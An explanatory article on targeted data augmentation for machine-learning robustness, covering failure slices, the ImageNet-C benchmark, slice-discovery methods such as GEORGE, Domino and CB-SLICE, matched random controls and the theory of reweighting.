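# Training on a model's failures: targeted data augmentation for robustness, and when its gains hold

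## What failure slices and targeted augmentation are

In targeted data augmentation, developers find kinds of input that a trained machine-learning model often gets wrong, add examples of those kinds to the training data, and train again. For example, they might add foggy photographs for an image classifier that misreads them, or more legal questions of a type that a language model often gets wrong. The aim is robustness, meaning accuracy that holds up when inputs differ from most of the training data. A harder question is whether the added examples also improve accuracy on kinds of input the developers didn't target.

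### Slices, shortcuts and shifts

A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a property, and a failure slice is one where the model's error is clearly higher than on the rest of the data. For example, a car detector may do well on cars in general but badly on vintage vehicles (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*). Researchers choose how large the gap must be. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the research paper behind that introduction, required ten percentage points in accuracy. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which repairs image classifiers with generated pictures, required only that accuracy be one point below the overall average and that the slice be rare. A one-point threshold flags more slices, including some where the model does only slightly worse than average.

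Models fail on slices for different reasons. Sometimes the training data holds too few examples of the slice. Sometimes the slice's labels are wrong, and adding more examples with the same wrong labels will not help. Sometimes the model relies on a spurious correlation, using a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. For example, models that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays have come to rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert as treatment, and so they miss untreated patients. Eyuboglu and colleagues deliberately produced such a failure by training a necktie detector on celebrity photographs sampled so that neckties and eyeglasses tended to appear together. The detector correctly reported no tie for 99.1% of all people without one, but for only 51.9% of those among them who wore glasses.

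When the data has subgroup labels, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. Blond men are an under-represented subgroup in *CB-SLICE* (2026), a paper on finding such slices automatically. If a hair-colour classifier were right on 95% of blond women, 97% of dark-haired people and 50% of blond men, its worst-group accuracy would be 50%, even if the data included very few blond men.

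Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. For example, *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that learns from one hospital's scans and does worse on another hospital's because the equipment differs. A corruption is narrower. It is a change to a single input, such as noise, blur or a typo, that leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a photograph of a dog in fog should still be labeled "dog".

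### ImageNet-C

Most work on images measures robustness to corruptions with the ImageNet-C benchmark, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection in 1,000 classes, and used software to corrupt them in 15 ways: three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each corruption is applied at five severities, which makes 75 versions of each photograph.

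To score a model on one corruption, they add up its error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network:

CE(corruption) = (sum of the model's errors at severities 1–5) / (sum of AlexNet's errors at severities 1–5)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions. It is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7. But mCE can fall simply because a network is a better classifier overall. ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures (23.9% against 43.5%), and once Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted the clean error, almost none of the apparent progress in robustness was left.

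They also asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and supplied four extra types for tuning. Under that rule, all 15 are held-out corruptions, types that appear in testing but never in training or in the selection of training data. Some later experiments deliberately break the rule by training on a few of the corruptions and testing on the others.

Wang and colleagues note that the benchmark's corruptions do not cover real-world variation, and they list companion datasets, including one built from ten corruptions chosen to look as unlike the original corruptions as possible. *SwordBench* (2026) applies the benchmark's corruptions to the image-and-text model CLIP and finds that Gaussian noise visibly lowers accuracy from severity 3 upward. Its experiments leave out severity 5 because it alters the pictures too drastically. At that level, it is less clear that the original answer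 is still correct.

### The loop

The SafeFix work shows the usual procedure from start to finish.

1. Train. The researchers trained a classifier on 80,000 celebrity photographs to tell whether a person wears lipstick.
2. Find failures. They checked its accuracy by hair colour, skin tone and expression. Red-haired people made up about 3% of the training photographs, and the classifier did worse on them than on average.
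3. Build data. An image generator edited existing training photographs to give people red hair, brown skin and a sad expression, keeping the lipstick label. A second model discarded edits that had not worked.
4. Retrain on the original photographs plus the new ones.
5. Test on the slice, and on everything else.

Steps 2 and 3 vary most. Developers may know the slice in advance, or they may use slice discovery, in which an algorithm searches for failure slices that the data's labels don't identify. They may generate new pictures, collect real ones, or corrupt those they already have. Or they may add no pictures and use reweighting, which makes chosen training examples count more in the training loss, the quantity that training reduces.

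Step 2 should also determine whether the data is at fault. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, continued the training of a language model and saw its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fall by almost half, to 25.14. They sorted the failures and found that the model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because the training code had left out the signal that teaches a model to stop. Restoring that signal raised the score to 66.44 with no change to the data, although the low score had seemed to call for more reasoning examples.

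The idea is older than deep learning. In the mid-1990s, Kah-Kay Sung and Tomaso Poggio trained a face detector, ran it on pictures without faces, and added its false alarms to the training set as counter-examples. Computer-vision researchers came to call this hard-example mining. Training on degraded pictures followed in the 2010s. Vasiljevic and colleagues, as Hendrycks and Dietterich recount, fine-tuned a network (trained it further) on blurred images in 2016 and found that training on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types. That same year, Zheng and colleagues found that noisy training images could make a network underfit, meaning that it failed to learn even its training data well.

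### One repair, four outcomes

Suppose developers test a road-scene classifier on 10,000 validation images held back from training, 500 of them foggy. It is right on 60% of the foggy images and 95% of the rest. That is 300 plus 9,025 correct answers, or 93.25% overall, which gives little hint of the problem with fog. The developers add foggy images to the training data and retrain. Accuracy rises to 80% on the foggy images and slips to 94.8% on the rest, so the model gets 100 more foggy images right and 19 fewer of the others. Overall accuracy rises to 94.06%. Accuracy on rainy images, which they test separately, stays at 62%.

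The overall score has changed by less than a point because few of the validation photographs are foggy. On a coast where half the photographs are foggy, the same two models would score 77.5% and 87.4%.

Whether the model became more robust depends on which images the developers test it on. It may get nearly all of the foggy pictures they added right, but that only shows that it has fitted its training data. On new foggy photographs it improved by 20 points, which is what most people mean by a successful repair. It did not improve on rain, a related slice that also hides outlines and lowers contrast, and it got slightly worse on clear-weather scenes. A report of "improved robustness" could be based on any of these results, and we cannot infer the result on rain from a gain on fog.

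Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, measured several of these outcomes in a real repair. People using their search tool found 30 narrow topics, all within six object classes, on which a large ImageNet classifier often failed. One topic was bananas on a kitchen countertop. The researchers fine-tuned the classifier on 20 pictures per topic, 600 in all. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on 600 generic pictures of the same six classes.

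| Accuracy (%) on | Before | After 600 generic pictures | After 600 targeted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures of the 30 topics | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| The same topics, pictures from Google | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| Other failure topics in the six classes | 61.0 | 65.6 | 74.7 |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| Five shifted datasets, all classes | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.2 |

The repair carried over to new images from the same slices, even when they came from a different source, and to some failures nobody had targeted. Gao and colleagues call those other topics conceptually unrelated, but they still show bananas, brooms and sandals, so they are not far from the targeted ones. Accuracy across all classes barely changed. The researchers also checked whether the repair caused new errors in similar settings, for example whether a model that learns to answer "banana" in kitchens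 stops recognising microwaves there. Accuracy on 19 such contrasting topics stayed at about 91%.

The effects of the SafeFix repair were more confined to the slices it targeted. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding pictures of pink and fabric objects raised accuracy on pink objects from 69.9% to 74.8% and on fabric objects from 65.9% to 75.6%. Accuracy on objects against a rocky background, an untargeted slice, did not change.

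### Why three sets of data

The 80% on fog is trustworthy only if the developers used one set of images to find the failure, another to repair it and a third to test the repair. If they test on the repair images, the model can score well by memorizing them. Testing on the images that revealed the failure is a subtler mistake. People pick a slice because the model did badly on it, and some of that is bad luck. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on every kind of input, and someone cuts the validation data into 200 slices of 50 images. By chance alone, about two of those slices will show an accuracy of 78% or less. If the developers then retrain the model on any data at all, accuracy on those two slices will appear to improve, moving back toward 90% to the extent that the model's mistakes now fall on different images.

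Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, observed this effect without any training. They gave a language model 128 attempts at each of 60 competition mathematics problems, and it never solved 25 of them. When they ran the unchanged model again, it solved 7 of those 25, each exactly once in 128 attempts. If the model had been trained between the two runs, those 7 solutions could have been mistaken for an effect of the training.

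A failure slice therefore needs confirming on fresh data before anyone spends money on it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed slices from discovery algorithms to 15 people, asked them to describe where the model was failing, and tested each description on new images that matched it. Some descriptions were wrong, and the number of images in the slice that fitted a description did not predict whether it was right. For example, a slice can look like a coherent set of stop signs in snow even when the model recognizes stop signs in snow as well as it recognizes other stop signs.

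Published repairs do not always use separate data to choose the slices and to score the repair. In the SafeFix experiments, Xu and colleagues used the same validation photographs for both. The retrained classifier got 567 of 621 photographs of red-haired people right, up from 559. That gain is about 1.3 percentage points, and an accuracy near 90% measured on 621 images has a standard error of about 1.2 points. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, even before accounting for the slice being chosen on the same photographs.

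Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable. If developers look at the test results, adjust the data and test again, they have begun to select data that suits that particular test. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran many rounds of experiments on training data. The study's protocol requires fresh held-out data for any revision guided by held-out results. The scores the agents could see kept improving over successive experiments, but the held-out scores did not always improve with them.

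### The matched random control

Even with clean data, a gain on fog may not be due to the fog pictures, because the retrained model has also seen more images and often taken more training steps, either of which could help by itself. A matched random control tests for this by repeating the training run with an equal amount of additional data, chosen without regard to the failures. If ordinary road photographs had raised fog accuracy from 60% to 66%, targeting would account for 14 of the 20 points gained.

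The generic pictures in Gao and colleagues' experiment served this purpose. They raised accuracy on the 30 topics by 9.9 points, while targeted pictures raised it by 18.6. A little under half of the 18.6-point gain therefore came from the targeting.

Targeted augmentation can also fail to help. In *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, Dobhal and Singh (2026) trained models to outline camouflaged animals and added 1,000 synthetic images aimed at the groups of photographs where the model was least certain. Their models scored about 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the targeted images beat 1,000 randomly chosen synthetic images by 0.0024, well within the variation between repeated runs. In case uncertainty was a poor guide to failure, they also aimed the images using the model's true errors on the test set, which no developer would have, but this made no measurable difference either.

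Dobhal and Singh point out a weakness in using a random set as the control. A targeted set aims at particular groups, but it is also lopsided, with most of the budget on a few groups. So they kept the same lopsided budget and shuffled which groups received it. The shuffled sets differed from random ones about as much as the targeted sets did. On one of their two networks, aiming the budget at the groups the model found easiest sharpened the outlines about as much as aiming it at the hardest. Conditions did not favour targeting, because the generator only painted new backgrounds around animals already in the training data, and about four fifths of the variation in error lay within the groups, which choosing between groups could not address.

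## How fragile examples are selected

Dobhal and Singh used the model's uncertainty to target their images, which is one of many ways to choose what to repair. The simplest methods score each example separately and need little beyond the model. Methods that group examples into slices rely on more assumptions. Some assume that images with the same weakness have similar representations in the network, while others assume that someone has already labelled the properties that matter.

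### Scoring one example at a time

Developers commonly select fragile examples by looking for high loss or low margin. Both scores are computed from the classifier's logits. The classifier computes one logit per class and predicts the class with the highest. The loss is large when the model gives the labelled class a low probability. The margin is the logit of the labelled class minus the highest logit among the other classes, so it is negative when the prediction differs from the label. Just Train Twice, a method for improving accuracy on subgroups where a model does poorly, uses a cruder rule and selects every training example that a first model gets wrong.

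Both scores can miss fragile examples because they describe the model's output at one exact input. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove this with a two-class model in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*. The logit of the correct class is A at the chosen image and falls by n for every unit the image moves in one direction, while the other logit stays at zero. If A is 10, the loss at the chosen image is only about 0.00005. But if n is 1,000, moving the image slightly more than 0.01 in that direction changes the predicted class. A and n are independent, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the model will classify nearby inputs correctly.

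They therefore alter each image, by flipping, shifting or partly erasing it, and measure how far the logits move:

stability score = ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖ / (‖x − x̃‖ + η)

Here x is the image, x̃ the altered copy, f the model's logits and η a small constant that prevents division by zero. Computing the score doesn't require labels. Despite the name, a high score means the model is unstable around that image.

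Asante and colleagues used it to make adversarial training cheaper. In adversarial training, developers train on images with tiny changes computed to make the model fail, and computing those changes for every image is slow. They computed them only for the 20% or 30% of each batch (the group of images in one training step) with the highest scores, and trained on the rest unaltered. Then they attacked the finished models with a longer version of the same attack. These are the results at 20% on three collections of small photographs:

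| Images attacked in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.1 | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| Random 20% | 32.0 | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| 20% by margin | 31.9 | 12.8 | 5.9 |
| 20% by loss | 29.5 | 13.2 | 7.7 |
| 20% by stability score | 38.5 | 18.3 | 12.9 |

(Accuracy under attack, %)

The random row is a matched control. Selecting by stability score beat it by 4 to 8 points, while selecting by margin or loss beat it only on CIFAR-100. Selecting by stability also did better than attacking every image, and on CIFAR-100 it cut training time from 36.6 to 16.0 minutes.

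This is good evidence that the choice of examples matters, but only for one kind of robustness. The test attack was the same type as the training attack, and the experiments included no fog, noise or blur. The theory behind the score is also narrower than it may seem. Asante and colleagues prove that the score never exceeds the model's steepest change near the image, provided that the altered copy is itself near the image. A high score is then real evidence of instability, while a low one may only mean that a single random alteration missed the problem. And flipping a photograph usually changes its pixels far more than the attack may, so the proof says little about the small neighbourhood in which the attack searches. (Developers can also score kinds of change instead of images, for example by ranking corruption types by how much they disturb the model.)

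Wrong labels are a bigger problem when examples are selected by loss or margin. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 images are mislabelled and that the model predicts the true class 95% of the time. It makes about 490 mistakes on the 9,800 correctly labelled images. It also disagrees with the label on nearly all of the other 200, because it usually predicts their true class. Almost three in ten of its apparent failures are then labelling errors. The share is probably higher among the examples with the highest loss, since the model is often confident about the mislabelled images, and training harder on these images teaches it wrong answers.

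The stability score ignores labels, so it does not favour mislabelled images in this way. But an image too blurred for anyone to identify could easily score high, because a small change may alter the model's guess. None of these scores identifies what the selected images have in common, which developers need to know to collect or generate more like them.

### Clustering inside the network

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method for finding groups within each class. Developers train a classifier with ordinary class labels. For each image, they take the activations of the last hidden layer, the numbers from which the network computes its answer. They reduce these to fewer dimensions and cluster them within each class. An automatic criterion sets the number of clusters by comparing how close points are to their own cluster and to the nearest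 other cluster.

Weak groups should show up in those activations because the activations alone determine the network's answer. If two groups within a class had the same distribution of activations, the network would be equally accurate on both. Groups with different accuracy must therefore differ in their activations, and the larger the accuracy gap, the easier they are to separate.

GEORGE needs class labels and the trained model, but no slice labels. It divides every class into clusters, including the parts where the model does well. Sohoni and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training pictures the background matches the bird, so classifiers learn to use the background and do badly on the exceptions. One cluster reliably contained about 95% of the water birds on land, but they made up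 only about 15% of its pictures. The training set has just 56 water birds on land, so the cluster held roughly 53 of them among about 350 pictures. A developer who looked through a few of those pictures would mostly see water birds on water.

Mixed clusters also make a failure look less severe than it is. The Waterbirds classifier was right on 97.3% of pictures overall. Its accuracy fell to 76.8% in its worst cluster, which revealed the problem, but it was only 63.3% in its worst true group.

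Results were better on handwritten digits, where Sohoni and colleagues had removed 95% of the eights. The best-matching cluster was 81% eights and contained 80% of them. In 60% of runs on photographs of skin lesions, GEORGE split one group of benign lesions in two, a division that the dataset's subclass labels did not mark. In one part, 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy to diagnose, compared with under 7% in the other.

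Choosing the number of clusters is difficult. Standard clustering methods often missed small groups, which are often the ones with low accuracy. Using too many clusters produced spurious ones that made the model look worse than it was. Even a correct cluster does not explain why the model fails. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish rare groups, which more weight in training can help, from groups that are inherently hard because they resemble another class. Reweighting cannot reduce the error on the second kind below a certain minimum.

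### Domino: clustering by type of mistake

GEORGE clusters images by their representations in the network, then checks where the network makes mistakes. Domino uses the mistakes as an input to the clustering. It works on a labelled validation set in three steps.

1. Embed. A second model, such as CLIP, turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, and it places a picture close to words that describe it.
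2. Slice. A mixture model assumes that each image comes from one of 25 hidden slices. Each slice has its own typical embeddings, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions.
3. Describe. For each slice, Domino subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class from the slice's own average, and picks the phrase that best matches the difference.

The second step searches for the slices that maximise

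Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

where Sⱼ is slice j, zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ its label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions matter relative to appearance. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10. A lower value gives slices that look more alike but may not be weak, and a higher one gives weak slices that may have no visible theme.

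Many of the 25 slices contain mostly correct answers, so Domino returns those where the proportions of labels and predictions differ most. If 90% of the people in a slice have no tie, but the model predicts no tie for only 40%, the difference is 50 points. Opposite errors can cancel out in this measure. If a slice held 100 people and the model missed all 50 ties and predicted a tie for each of the 50 people without one, labels and predictions would both be half ties, and the difference would be zero although every answer was wrong. Domino reduces this risk by starting each slice from a single type of answer, such as false alarms.

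To test it, Eyuboglu and colleagues planted slices, as they did with the necktie detector. They picked a group already labelled in the data, then made it rare (1% to 10% of its class), mislabelled 1% to 30% of its examples, or correlated the class label with another attribute. They kept the cases where the trained model did fail on the group: 984 with photographs, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity.

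Domino recovered the planted slice in 36% of these 1,235 settings, and earlier methods did so in at most 23%. The 36% probably understates Domino's performance somewhat, because a trained model can also have weak slices that nobody planted, and finding those did not count.

The best method for finding fragile examples depends on why the model fails on them. On rare and mislabelled groups in photographs, Domino's clustering scored about twice as high as the next-best method. On correlated groups, it lost to a much simpler method that sorts images by true label and predicted label. This makes sense because if a model takes glasses as a sign of a necktie, most of the people it wrongly labels as wearing a tie will be wearing glasses. Developers who suspect a shortcut can start by looking through those mislabelled images.

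The names were less reliable. Domino's first-choice phrase matched the planted slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of the photograph settings, depending on the cause. A wrong name doesn't affect reweighting, which needs only a list of the images in the slice. But an image generator needs a description, and a wrong one leads it to produce the wrong pictures.

### Concepts a person has already named

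*CB-SLICE* starts from named concepts, which avoids unnamed clusters. It requires a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts concepts such as "black bill" or "lake" and then uses only those predictions to classify the image. Training this model requires images with concept labels.

The method keeps only the validation images that the model got wrong. For each concept i, it switches the concept on and off and measures how much the answer changes:

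Tᵢ = (1 − cᵢ) · KL(ŷ with i off ‖ ŷ) + cᵢ · KL(ŷ with i on ‖ ŷ)

Here cᵢ is the predicted probability of the concept, ŷ is the model's original distribution over classes, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. For each class, the method keeps the ten concepts with the highest average scores. It then clusters the errors by these concepts, favouring clusters whose members share both their true concepts and the concepts the model predicted, and lists the concepts that most determine whether an image falls in a cluster.

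Konforti and colleagues, who developed it, compared six methods on planted slices. One test used Waterbirds, and another used pairs of handwritten digits that the model had to add. In the digit test, the researchers made the pair 2 and 2 rare and coloured 90% of the pairs of ones red so that the model would rely on the colour. The table shows the share of each method's best-matching cluster that belonged to the planted slice, first among the ten most typical images and then in the whole cluster.

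| Method | Waterbirds, top ten | Waterbirds, whole cluster | Digits, top ten | Digits, whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| K-means | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

HiBug2 searches for combinations of labelled attributes on which accuracy is low. Capability trees do something similar for language models by sorting test questions into a hierarchy of skills. K-means groups examples by appearance alone, and Spotlight looks for regions of high loss.

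CB-SLICE clearly did best, but it had several advantages. It clustered only the model's errors, while most of the other methods had to search the whole validation set. The accuracies that Konforti and colleagues report imply that the two planted slices accounted for about 51 of the Waterbirds model's roughly 115 errors, or 44%, but they made up only 5% of the validation set. CB-SLICE also returned ten clusters on Waterbirds against Domino's four, and the score counts only the best match, so more clusters mean more chances. Finally, its list of concepts included the backgrounds and the colour red, which define the planted slices. A developer facing an unknown failure may not have the right concept on the list.

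Scores also vary a lot between tests. In *FACTS* (2023), Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues reported a perfect score of 1.0 for Domino on Waterbirds, but their test set had hundreds of pictures from each weak slice, while Konforti and colleagues had 44 pictures of water birds on land. On NICO++, a set of photographs where each class had five weak slices, Domino scored only 0.24 to 0.27, and failure directions, a method that finds one weak direction per class, scored 0.19. The *FACTS* method scored 0.56 to 0.62. It trains a second model, restricted so strongly that it learns mainly the shortcut, and then clusters images partly by that model's outputs. *GH-ESD* (2025), a paper on finding slices in object detection, points out that most existing tests plant a few simple shortcuts. High scores on Waterbirds may therefore be a poor guide to performance on messier data.

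Concepts can show what kind of fix a slice needs. In one cluster of digit pairs, the model read both digits correctly but gave the wrong sum because the pair was rare in training, so an obvious fix is to add more examples of that pair. In another cluster, it misread a 3 as a 2, which calls for more varied 3s. On Waterbirds, the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. One cluster of its errors came from wrongly judging birds to be medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. Adding more land birds on water might not fix those errors.

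The slices may also be less useful to developers who want to repair an ordinary classifier, because they describe the concept model's failures, which can differ from the classifier's. An ordinary network correctly classified 75.0% of water birds on land, compared with only 47.7% for the concept model in the table.

### Slices that are weak only by chance

All of these methods can return slices that are not weak, and small slices make this more likely. In the earlier example, the model was right 90% of the time on all 200 slices. With 30 examples per slice instead of 50, it would make three mistakes per slice on average. The chance of six or more mistakes in a slice, which puts accuracy at 80% or below, is 7.3%. So about 15 of the 200 slices would appear at least ten points worse than the rest, the gap that Eyuboglu and colleagues required. With the one-point gap from the SafeFix work, four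 mistakes are enough, and about 71 slices would look weak.

If each of the 200 slices had 300 examples, almost none would fall ten points short by chance. Developers without that much data can retest the 15 suspect slices on 30 fresh examples each, and about one would fall short again. However, the retest also discards some real failures, since a slice with a true accuracy of 75% has only about a 64% chance of looking weak both times.

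Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, built a stricter check for language models, called JANUS. It starts from a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares error rates with and without each property. Then it shuffles the yes/no labels among the questions to create decoys, which show how large a gap chance alone can produce. If there are L real properties and K decoys, and R real properties and D decoys exceed some gap, the estimated share of false findings is

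(L / K) · D / R

Suppose, for example, that five of 41 properties and three of 100 decoys pass. Chance would account for about 1.2 of the five properties, or 25%. That is above JANUS's limit of 10%, so JANUS would require a larger gap. Properties that pass must then show a gap of at least ten points in the same direction on separate questions.

On 160 artificial questions, JANUS confirmed a large difference in error rates that the researchers had built in. Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others. On samples from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed no such difference, although SliceLine, a slice discovery program, had found groups with high error rates in both.

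That does not show that the model had no weak slices there. In simulations with the same sample sizes, Repantis and colleagues planted a property that raised the error rate by 15 points, and JANUS confirmed it less than 10% of the time. To find a planted property in 80% of simulations, JANUS needed a gap of about 36 points in two of the set-ups and 46 in the third. It also produced some false findings. When the researchers shuffled the errors to remove any real pattern, JANUS still confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of runs in the set-up with 41 properties, compared with 1.4% for a standard statistical correction for multiple tests. An audit with only 115 to 160 questions can therefore find very large failures but will miss most of the moderate ones that developers might want to repair.

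Testing a slice on new examples helps rule out chance as the cause of a low score, but not wrong labels. If three of the 30 examples in a slice have the wrong label, a model that is right 90% of the time will score about 81%. If the same annotators or automatic rules label the new examples, the slice will probably look weak again. Test questions with no correct answer cause the same problem, because each new model fails them too. Developers need to read some of a slice's failures and check their labels before building training data for it.

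## What theory says about reweighting and adding examples

Once developers have confirmed a failure slice, they can give its existing examples more weight in training or add new ones. When a model is large enough to fit all of its training data, reweighting may barely change the final model, while a single new example can move its decision boundary.

### The training objectives

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over n examples:

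L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model with parameters θ, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is the loss. A slice with 1% of the examples supplies only 1% of the terms.

Reweighting multiplies each term by a weight:

L_w(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In classical statistics, the right weight for an input is its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the training data. If fog appears in 5% of the training photographs and 50% of the photographs in use, foggy photographs get a weight of 10 and the others about 0.53. Developers who don't know the future mix often weight each group by the inverse of its size, so that all groups contribute equally.

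Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, sets the weights during training. It minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. Training alternates between two updates:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η · L_g(θ)), then rescale so that the q's sum to 1

θ ← θ − α · Σ_g q_g ∇L_g(θ)

The numbers η and α are step sizes, and q_g is the current weight of group g. Suppose two groups each start with a weight of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With η = 0.1, one update changes the weights to about 0.475 and 0.525. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, the weights would reach 0.27 and 0.73.

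Targeted augmentation adds m examples to the sum:

L_aug(θ) = (1/(n+m)) [Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ ℓ(f(x̃ⱼ), yⱼ)]

If x̃ is an exact copy of a training image, that image's loss appears twice in the sum, which is the same as doubling its weight, apart from a constant factor. When training draws examples at random, the image turns up twice as often, so the average step is also the same. A corrupted copy adds a new term to the sum, which reweighting the original images cannot do. For example, a model can have almost no loss on a clear photograph and a large loss on the same photograph in fog, and training on both pushes it to reduce the second loss while keeping the first low.

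### A boundary on a line

Suppose each input is a single number x. There are 100 negative examples at 0, 100 positives at 4 and one minority positive at 2. Logistic regression gives each input the score wx + b and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero, so the decision boundary is at c = −b/w.

Any boundary between 0 and 2 classifies all 201 examples correctly. The loss can then always fall further if the slope w gets steeper, so it has no minimum at any finite w, a property of logistic loss that *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) takes as its starting point. Once the slope is fairly steep, the loss on a correctly classified example is about e to the power of minus its distance from the boundary times w. If the minority example has weight k, the total loss is therefore close to

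100 · e^(−wc) + k · e^(−w(2−c))

The positives at 4 are too far from the boundary to matter. For a given slope, the boundary with the lowest loss is

c ≈ 1 + ln(100/k) / (2w)

| Slope w | Minority weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.47 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

As the slope grows, the boundary approaches 1 regardless of the weight. This is the maximum-margin boundary, halfway between the closest examples of the two classes.

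Adding a corrupted copy of the minority example at 1.5 makes that copy the closest positive, so the boundary tends to 0.75, again regardless of weights. The model now correctly classifies a new positive at 0.9, which it would have got wrong before, but misclassifies a new negative at 0.8, which it would have got right. A copy at 2.5 would not have moved the boundary, because the example at 2 would still be the closest positive. In this setting, an added example helps only if it is harder than those already in the training set, which is an argument for targeting.

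The example depends on three assumptions, one of which is that some boundary separates the classes. If ten of the negatives were at 3, no boundary would. A boundary below 2 would misclassify those ten, and a boundary just above 3 would misclassify the minority positive. If we count weighted mistakes, the lower boundary has the smaller total once the minority weight exceeds 10, so weights matter again.

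Another assumption is that training continues until the loss is nearly zero. Early stopping keeps the slope low, and so does an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss. At slope 5, the weight still moves the boundary from 1.47 to 1.00. The slope also grows slowly, because the gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−w). With a fixed step size, going from slope 5 to slope 20 multiplies the number of steps by about three million, so a developer could easily stop long before the effect of the weights had faded.

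The last assumption is that training finds the largest-margin boundary among those that fit the data. Equivalently, it finds the smallest parameters that classify every example correctly by at least a fixed amount. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* stresses that this is specific to gradient descent, and that optimisers such as Adam change which boundary training finds.

### How weights fade in deep networks

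Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether real networks behave like the example. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test photographs the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights no longer had a clear effect.

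The weights also had little lasting effect on how the networks labeled individual photographs. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label to a test picture, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, which smooths out some randomness.

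Byrd and Lipton got the same result after flipping 5% of the training labels. The network fitted the wrong labels too, so there was still no trade-off between examples. But removing images from one class had a lasting effect that reweighting did not undo. This fits the boundary example, where deleting the point at 2 would move the boundary to 2.

Their experiment on text gives a reason not to apply the result too widely. When they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the differently weighted models took more than 100 passes to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Among regularisation methods, an L2 penalty preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. In a residual network, weights still mattered after 1,000 passes, but for reasons Byrd and Lipton could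 not explain, this effect disappeared when they removed batch normalisation, a step that rescales the network's internal values.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of the fading for fixed weights. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to weights that change during training, as they do in group DRO. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is the technical name for ordinary average-loss training.)

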